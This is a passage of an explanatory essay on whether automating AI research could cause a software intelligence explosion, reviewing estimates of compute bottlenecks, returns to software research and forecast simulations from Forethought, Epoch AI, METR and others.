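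Time is a separate limit. The longer run in Cheng and colleagues' comparison had 350 training steps. If each step had to wait for attempts that last an hour, such a run would take about two weeks. If the attempts lasted a day, it would take almost a year. Developers can shorten the wait by letting slow attempts finish while training continues, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. Faster software also helps when the model spends most of an attempt generating text. Neither faster software nor extra researchers shorten the time the model spends waiting for an outside program or a person to respond.

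Post-training recipes also have many parts that may interact. Suppose a developer is considering ten changes, each either on or off. If their effects are independent, 11 runs are enough, one for the original recipe and one for each change. If any change can alter the effect of any other, the developer may need to test all 1,024 combinations. At about 3,750 GPU-hours per run, typical of Khatri and colleagues' first trials, 11 runs would take about 41,000 GPU-hours (roughly $100,000), and 1,024 runs would take about 3.8 million (roughly $10 million). Gains overlapped in their tests, which suggests that the number of runs needed is between these two.

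Simpler training recipes may reduce the number of experiments developers need. *JustRL* (2025) trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters in a single stage with fixed settings. They matched or beat models trained in several stages with a planned order of tasks, and took half as much compute to train. The result covers only small models so far, but if it also holds for large ones, much of the complexity that multiplies experiments may be unnecessary.

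### Ways around a shortage of experiments

Forethought replies to the objection by questioning how well the manufacturing estimates apply. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would raise it by factors of thousands. They also usually study periods of a year or so. Over longer periods, σ seems closer to 1, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that make better use of whatever they have most of. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. However, a new way of doing research may itself need testing, and more thinking doesn't make the tests run faster.

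The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of adding workers rather than improving them. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Their median guess was six times. At the σ Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed up progress by only about six times. The two figures are unlikely to both be right unless AI could do no better than the best people. With only eight respondents, though, the survey is weak evidence against any value of σ.

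Much of Forethought's case rests on what abundant labour could do with a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing runs early, test ideas at a smaller size and make every program more efficient, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Forethought considers it implausible that the ceiling on the pace of research is below ten times today's pace, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times, which would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. It concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling, since nobody has measured one.

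Forethought infers from this range that a shortage of compute would make little difference in the early stages, while labour is 10 to 1,000 times today's level. The formula supports this at 10 times today's labour but not at 1,000 times. At 10 times, the pace is 2.8 times today's if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times if σ is 1. At 1,000 times, the figures are 10 and 32, so the shortage cuts the pace by about two-thirds.

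The most important reply is that software progress makes experiments cheaper. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, software quality A improves at a rate of

θ × A^φ × F^λ

where F is the research effort that labour and experiments produce together, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past improvements affect the next ones, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If both inputs double whenever A doubles, F doubles as well, whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1, the same as when labour can easily replace compute.

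Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those close to the frontier, which moves as models improve. If a company uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model, an experiment on that model takes as much compute as one on the old model did. As Whitfill and Wu note, efficiency then cancels out of the calculation, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A company could avoid this for a while by holding capability constant and training the same model with less and less compute. It would then have more AI researchers and could run more experiments, but the researchers would not be smarter.

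Forethought replies that, by this argument, software progress should already have slowed. For a decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet software progress has not slowed. This reply is good for the world as a whole, but it may not hold for frontier companies. Their compute has grown faster than the world total, and GPT-5's smaller final run left OpenAI with more compute relative to the size of its training runs, as Epoch AI observes. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that small experiments could miss methods that help only at scale.

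Forethought's last argument is that AI researchers need only one route that avoids the shortage. If pretraining experiments require too much compute, they could work on scaffolds, generated data or better use of small trials. However, progress in one area can leave another as the limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which two processes each use half of the total compute. If AI can improve only one of them, even an infinite improvement at most doubles overall efficiency. A route around the shortage would therefore have to improve the whole system or lead to further routes.

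Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines a software explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. The range is wide because no one knows σ well.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its view of the obstacles several times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that outsiders can't check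 the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Measurements like this could eventually rule out low values of σ. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, AI labour can at most double the pace of research, so a company that tripled its pace through AI labour alone would rule that value out. METR's range for Anthropic's speedup, 1.3 to 3, is too wide to show whether the speedup exceeds 2. The estimate also comes mainly from benchmark scores rather than research output, and Anthropic was securing more compute in 2026, so its speedup is only indirect evidence of what AI labour could do with a fixed stock of chips.

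### Experiments that could measure σ

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from statistics on past spending and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. Random assignment avoids a problem in Whitfill and Wu's data, where companies may have bought more compute for reasons that also made their researchers more productive. Another is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in progressively larger ones. If most do, a company can replace large experiments with small ones, and a fixed stock of chips limits it less. Only a few companies could test this at the frontier, because it requires a frontier training run.

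Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing labour as well as experiment compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

The three answers are enough to show whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is 1, the gain from doubling both researchers and compute equals the product of the gains from doubling each alone. Suppose managers expect 1.2 times the progress from doubling researchers, 1.5 times from doubling compute and 2 times from doubling both. The product of the separate gains is 1.8, which is less than 2, so each input multiplies progress by a larger factor when the other is plentiful, and σ is below 1. A product above 2 would put σ above 1.

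It is hard to estimate σ from the effect of doubling an input. In the first table, twice the labour raises the pace of research by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2. Managers can't guess precisely enough to tell these apart, and an experiment would need many teams to detect the difference. With 100 times the labour, the pace is 2 times today's at σ = 0.5 and 30 times at σ = 2, but no manager has experience of an increase that large.

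AI labour makes the larger test possible. A company could give some teams 100 times as many agents as others and hold each team's experiment compute fixed. If the extra agents added little, the teams might not have had enough compute for their experiments, or the agents might have run out of ideas they could find. The company could tell which by giving some of the agent-rich teams more compute too, which would help only if experiments had been the limit. The trial would have to last long enough for teams to change how they work. Otherwise it would measure only the short-run σ, which is probably lower.

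## How to calculate whether the feedback sustains itself

With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if better software increases research effort faster than new improvements become harder to find.

Most calculations use a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI software, it is

growth rate of A = θ × F^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as software improves. This is Whitfill and Wu's formula with both sides divided by A, so β equals 1 − φ.

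Suppose software efficiency doubles and λ is 1. If β is 1.5, research effort has to rise 2.8-fold (2^1.5) to keep progress at the same rate. If β is 0.5, a 1.4-fold rise is enough. When AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort doubles. Progress therefore slows if β is 1.5 and accelerates if β is 0.5.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It is 0.67 in the first case and 2 in the second. If research is fully automated and the number of chips is fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

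The two cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also illustrate this. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, r is ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63. If each takes one and a half times as much, r is ln 2/ln 1.5, or 1.71, and infinitely many doublings, each shorter than the last, would take only eight months in total. No real system can do this, so r must eventually fall. Forethought accepts this but sees no reason why the limit should lie just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

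Researchers can estimate r from historical data on research done by people. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or 1.58. If effort also triples, r is 1.

### Published estimates of r

The lowest of the main estimates of r comes from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts it at 0.83, according to Tadepalli. Ho and Whitfill used a similar method for computer vision and language models and got central estimates above 1.

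| Estimate | What it compares | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Progress of chess programs and research effort | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Fall in training compute and growth in published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Fall in training compute and growth in published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, growing compute | Several fields, with allowances for other gains | none given | 1–4 |
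| Forethought, fixed compute | The same, reduced because chips stay fixed | none given | 0.5–2 |

Chess has the best data on results because researchers can use programs' ratings to follow progress over time, whereas for vision and language they have only an average rate. But chess programs are very different from language models, and Forethought considers image recognition the more relevant comparison. It also cites central estimates of 1.6 for how much practice data game-playing AI needs, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

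The estimates for vision and language are weakest in how they measure research effort. A count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. It also leaves out most of the work done inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and its spending on compute by 1.3. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, research effort grew by about 1.15. Dividing their figure of 1.1 for software progress by this gives an r of 0.96, half the estimate based on papers. This second estimate leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also uses. That research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

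Forethought got its range of 1 to 4 for r by adjusting efficiency figures upward. It allowed up to a doubling for scaffolds, fine-tuning and faster generation, which multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. It then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while compute was growing. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. A value above 1 would not be unusual in computing. Forethought cites an r of about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but warns that both may be too high.

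Ho and Whitfill make a larger cut for fixed chips, dividing r by three. If σ is 1 and experiment compute can't grow, extra AI researchers add only to the third of research effort that comes from labour. The central estimates fall to 0.63 for language models, 0.42 for vision and 0.32 for OpenAI, all below 1. The cut is too large if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought argues. Whether r is above 1 with fixed chips therefore depends on how large useful experiments have to be, which nobody has settled.

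The formula itself may also fail. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, while an explosion could multiply the number of AI researchers by thousands within a few years. The formula has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With infinitely many researchers, it gives infinite progress immediately, even though experiments would take time to run. It also doesn't account for how good the researchers are, and infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably contribute very little.

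### A threshold for research productivity

Cunningham and colleagues bring in the quality of AI researchers by following the feedback through the capability of the models. In their main calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor is the same ratio of growth rates as r. The second is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and the third is how much more capable models become when software becomes more efficient.

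For the first factor, Cunningham and colleagues use the historical estimate that software efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, since the staff of leading companies and the world's supply of AI chips have both grown at about that rate. The return is therefore ln 3/ln 3, or 1. However, the efficiency estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023, while the figures for staff and chips are more recent. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the return was above 1. They also leave out the recent growth in inference used for research, and including it would lower the return.

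They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Comparing models with different amounts of training compute gives a slope of about 6.5 points for each log point of compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × 0.69). They assume that doubling efficiency does the same. The condition becomes

1 × response of research × 6.5 > 1

The response of research must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

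To see why this is the threshold, suppose researchers make software 10% more efficient, which improves the models by about 0.6 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by a little under 10%, which in time produces another efficiency gain as large as the first. If each point raises effort by only 9%, the second gain is under 6%, the third is a little over 3%, and all the rounds together add up to about 2.4 times the original gain. Feedback that weak would speed up progress considerably while companies kept adding people and chips, but it would die out if they stopped.

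The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for recent progress. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster, and a METR trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9% a point (ln(4)/16). To average 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

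Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is a self-assessment, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% a point over the same 16 points. It also describes people's output with AI, which is only part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4), or 3% a point. The fourfold gain and the 16 points also belong to different models, so they match only loosely.

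Anthropic's most dramatic figure is that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but even if research output had risen by that much over 16 points, the gain would be 13% a point, which is also below the threshold.

These are all averages, and the current response may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was almost useless to them. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine of the 16 points, the response over those nine points was 15%, right at the threshold. The average could therefore stay below the threshold for some time after the current response has passed it.

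A second way to estimate the response doesn't depend on surveys. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the value of one ECI point, expressed as extra inference compute, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Older work by Epoch AI implies that one point is worth about 15 to 30% more inference compute. No company publishes the spending share, but if a point is worth 30%, the share would have to be about half for the response to reach the threshold. If a point is worth 15%, even spending the entire research budget on AI researchers would fall just short. If this estimate is right, companies are unlikely to cross the threshold until AI does a large part of their research. However, it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and it predates today's agents.

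Better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which the three-factor condition leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect as a separate loop in their appendix. It could make the feedback sustain itself even if the main loop were too weak to do so alone. They think this added loop is weak at present because agents in METR's training speedrun stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

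### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli criticizes models that combine all research effort into a single quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on them per unit of compute.

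With chips and human researchers fixed, an explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI completes its tasks faster, but the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

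The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.86 is the annual growth, in log points, of staff at leading AI companies, or about 2.4-fold a year. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science benchmark (1.17). The other half is split equally between language-model pretraining (0.99), image recognition (0.92) and the part of pretraining progress that Gundlach and colleagues found to apply at any scale (0.09).

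Nobody has a full public list of research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the capability return from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task longer than that. From the time people took on METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that is left for people. The horizon has grown by 1.93 log points a year, and he credits 46% of this to software. With a parameter of 1.31 for how work is spread across long and short tasks, the human share of the work shrinks by 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or 1.16 log points a year. How much this helps depends on how well progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. Tadepalli sets this elasticity at 0.61, which gives

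1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = about 3.5

With unrounded inputs, his figure is 3.45, which looks comfortably high, though the evidence on long tasks is thin. The estimate of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest measured task took 18.5 hours. Replacing 1.31 with 0.52, the lowest value he considers, would still give a capability return of about 1.4. The assumption about task length is more doubtful. Choosing the right experiment may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of programming, in which case a longer horizon automates less research than the model implies.

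Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the share of draws depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The data are also noisy, and they describe a period when people did most of the research and compute was growing. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did, so the 49% depends largely on how he weighted the efficiency estimates. The efficiency return would be 1.36 using only the inference estimate and 0.10 using only Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent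 estimate.

The measure of research effort matters as much. If experiment compute counts as an input alongside staff, effort grows by about 1.15 log points a year and the efficiency return falls to 0.8. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate gives a return of 4.4. The return of 0.8 suits a company that makes most of its own discoveries and 4.4 suits one that mainly uses discoveries made elsewhere, with leading companies somewhere in between.

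Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers. It leaves out training runs and experiments, so a shortage of compute for either could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1. Other omissions could lead the model to understate the prospects for an explosion. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that task, and the model never reaches full automation. The 49% is therefore not an upper limit either.

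Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is too weak at present. Their threshold concerns how much improving AI adds to research now, while his conditions concern the long run, as AI takes over more tasks. Both could be right if AI still does too little of the research for progress to sustain itself today but will eventually do enough.

### What the shift away from pretraining changes

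Both calculations need a rate of software progress, and estimates since 2024 may include gains that came from reinforcement learning (RL) compute that outsiders didn't record. Neither paper estimates the size of this effect, so the arithmetic below is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose researchers measure a threefold software gain a year, but half of it, in log terms, comes from unrecorded RL compute. The true gain is then the square root of 3, or about 1.7-fold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold doubles to 1/(0.5 × 6.5), or about 31% per ECI point. Research productivity would then have to rise about 140-fold over 16 points, instead of twelvefold.

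This correction applies to newer estimates, many of which are higher than the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues used. It does not apply to the threefold rate itself, because the data behind that rate end before reasoning models appeared. The next table shows the threshold that each rate implies if everything else in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation stays the same.

| Software gain per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
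|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (half of a measured 3× is compute) | 0.5 | 31% |
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs, as Cunningham and colleagues cite them) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× (Anson Ho's essay) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, a response of 9% would be enough, and progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. Published estimates of software progress therefore differ enough to change the answer. But the tenfold rate covers post-training, where uncounted compute is most likely. If compute accounted for half of the tenfold gain in log terms, the true rate would be about 3.2-fold and the threshold would return to about 15%.

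Tadepalli's result is even more sensitive, since his efficiency return is only 1.07. It drops below 1 if just 7% of the measured efficiency gain comes from added compute, and to 0.53 if half of it does. His main measure is the cost of running models, which training compute can also affect, because developers can train a model for longer so that it needs less compute to run. According to a study he cites, a tenfold saving in inference takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, a developer could get half of the yearly 3.2-fold saving (a factor of 1.8) by using 1.8 to 3.2 times as much training compute, without any new methods.

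Unrecorded compute could also distort the slope of 6.5. If the newest and highest-scoring models used more compute than was recorded, each unit of compute added fewer ECI points than the slope implies, and the threshold would be even higher. Software gains that work only at large scale would also raise the threshold, because with a fixed stock of chips, a more efficient method would add less capability than the same increase in compute.

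The shift to post-training could also strengthen the feedback. If AI can automate post-training research more easily than pretraining research, each extra ECI point adds more research effort, for example 18% instead of 9%. The table shows the product of the three factors for each combination. The feedback sustains itself only if that product exceeds 1.

| Case | Return | Response per ECI point | Product |
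|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate from the fourfold gain | 1 | 9% | 0.6 |
| Half of the software gain is compute | 0.5 | 9% | 0.3 |
| Easier automation doubles the response | 1 | 18% | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.5 | 18% | 0.6 |
| Both, but the response quadruples | 0.5 | 36% | 1.2 |

If the shift halves the return and doubles the response, the two changes cancel out. The evidence for either change is incomplete. Outsiders don't know how much of the measured software gain comes from RL compute, and most of agents' success in post-training has been in fine-tuning small models rather than in RL. A larger response may also not last if agents speed up only some kinds of improvement.

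## How to turn the estimates into a forecast of speed and size

Even if r is above 1, progress could accelerate too slowly to matter much or stop soon after it starts. A forecast also needs estimates of how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, combines these two estimates with r in a simulation. The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can do all of its research, and holds the company's chips fixed from then on.

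### The initial speed-up and r

Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up by much less because experiment compute stays the same.

Five AI researchers who answered a survey guessed that such systems would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought credits half of recent progress to software, so it takes this to mean that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28. A simple formula gives 15 by multiplying two factors. Having 30 times as many researchers working in parallel contributes only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some of each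 other's work. Having each of them think 30 times as fast contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Forethought chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements. The formula also sets σ to 1. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, even 900 times as much labour would at most double the pace, which is the bottom of Forethought's range.

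For r, Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. It got these figures by adjusting an estimate from image recognition several times. One adjustment multiplies r by 1.45 to allow for post-training. Without it, the median would be about 0.8, and progress would be more likely to slow down than to accelerate. The factor is a guess, and Forethought concedes that post-training may have steeply diminishing returns when the base model stays the same.

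### How far software could improve

To estimate the limits of software, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. It puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP and assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP. AI could then become about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. Both figures are uncertain, so Forethought allows for two to six orders of magnitude.

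Human learning could itself be much more efficient, and Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data | 10–100,000× |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3–10× |
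| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Better communication between copies | 3–10× |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14, or about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of this range to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

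The first row of the table has the widest range, and its basis is weak. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a language model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 10^14 or so synapses as parameters and assumes that a person takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 in total. By the Chinchilla ratio, the brain has far too little data, but a rule for language models may not apply to brains, and a second of sight and sound surely contains more information than one token.

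Past progress also gives little reason for confidence in Forethought's range. The low end is a millionfold, while the largest gain in training efficiency that Forethought found in Epoch AI's work was about 100-fold over three years.

### What the simulation finds

Forethought ran the simulation many times, drawing values at random from these ranges. The table gives the share of runs that reached each amount of progress within the stated time.

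| Overall AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and says it has little faith in the exact numbers. ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2 and three years before o3. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a new approach to AI or far more room for improvement than Forethought expects.

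Forethought's simulation measures software by the research labour it provides and assumes that this labour has recently doubled every three months. The median initial speed-up is eightfold, which shortens the first doubling time to 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. At the median values of p (0.3) and r (1.2), each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

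Three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress, because compute no longer contributes its half of the total. That is 24 doublings, which take a little over six months. If r stayed at 1.2, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in 11 months, so Forethought makes r fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. The falling r also makes the 24 doublings take somewhat longer.

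The distance to the limits matters most for the largest forecasts. Three years of progress uses up only part of the available room, even at the low end of the range. Ten years of progress in one year is possible only if the limits are more than ten orders of magnitude away and r stays high until software nears them.

The results also depend on how much of recent progress came from software. If software's share was 50%, making software progress eight times as fast would give four times the recent overall pace. Tadepalli calculated a share of 31% to 71% for time-horizon growth, which would give 2.5 to 5.7 times the recent pace. If unrecorded RL compute has inflated these estimates of software's share, the low end is more realistic.

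These probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the research and that the company never pauses for safety or legal checks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Multiplying 30% by 57% gives about a 17% chance that full automation happens by the end of 2028 and is followed by a year with at least three years' worth of progress. This estimate is rough because Redwood Research and Forethought may mean different things by full automation.

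### A speed-up without an explosion

Automation can make progress much faster even if r is below 1. The next table uses Forethought's formula, with p at 0.3 and r held constant, to calculate the years of overall progress in the first year after automation.

| Initial speed-up of software | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.8 years | 1 year |
| 8× | 1.9 years | 4 years |
| 32× | 3.6 years | 16 years |

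With r at 0.7, progress slows throughout the year, but a 32-fold initial speed-up still produces more than three years of progress. By the end of that year, software is improving only about 2.5 times as fast as it did before automation. So one very fast year would not show that the feedback sustains itself.

In the top row, by contrast, automation only doubles the pace of software progress. With a fixed stock of chips, AI would then improve no faster overall than it does today, because growth in compute currently provides half of progress.

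A real company would probably keep buying chips, which would allow a lasting speed-up. Davidson estimates its size in *Speed-up calculator* and credits the basic point to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. When r is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and together they multiply the pace of progress by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 3.3 if r is 0.7. The research workforce also grows faster than hiring would allow, because new chips can run more AI researchers and train better ones. Davidson's quick guess is that software progress would become 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast.

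### Growth spurts

Forethought's simulation treats software as a single quantity, but AI will probably improve some parts of training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They describe a case in which a developer needs two processes and the compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose the first process is pretraining and the second is post-training, both efficiencies start at 2, and AI can improve only post-training. Overall efficiency starts at 1. A tenfold improvement in post-training raises it to 1/(1/2 + 1/20), or about 1.82, and a hundredfold improvement raises it to about 1.98. It can never exceed 2, because pretraining still takes as much compute as before.

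The feedback weakens long before it reaches that limit. At the start, making post-training 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% adds only 0.09%. Better post-training then helps the next model so little that a loop that could sustain itself at first would probably die out. If post-training used only a sixth of the compute, roughly the share in the outside estimate for DeepSeek-R1, even a perfect method would raise overall efficiency by at most 20%.

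However, the equation assumes that a developer needs a fixed amount of each process, and recent AI history suggests otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques behind GPT-5 let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold, so better post-training saved far more than its small share of the cost. Nobody knows whether another substitution of that size is available.

A second cause of growth spurts is that some improvements have a low limit. If the programs that do a model's arithmetic use half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs. A spurt could resume if AI learned to improve whatever was holding progress back. Several spurts in a row might be hard to distinguish from steady acceleration while they lasted.

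### Narrow and broad capabilities

The abilities that speed up AI research may also improve without much change in AI's other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from a broad one, which determines how useful AI is in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow capability, so software efficiency could accelerate while economic output hardly changed. This could happen, for example, if AI surpassed people at optimizing code but lacked the data to surpass them at other work.

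They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics and other work that a program can check. It could also raise benchmark scores without producing the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system can get good at solving problems only if it has access to a source of problems. It claims that the only source is slow, difficult work in the real world, which AI researchers inside a data centre can't speed up. If so, Forethought's "years of progress" would be misleading, because three years of ordinary progress include what companies learn from users and new kinds of data.

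The claim seems too strong for mathematics and programming, where models already learn from generated problems with automatic checks. It is more plausible for fields such as biology, where Chan, Winter and colleagues expect progress to rely more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while optimizing for a benchmark score, finds a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep updating their weights after release. Models would then need less real-world experience, but they would still need some.

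### Retraining as a brake

AI researchers can produce new ideas continuously, but many help only after a developer has trained a new model. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. To finish a three-month run in 11 days on the same chips, a developer has to use an eighth of the compute. An eightfold gain in training efficiency would only make up for that reduction, so the model would be no more capable.

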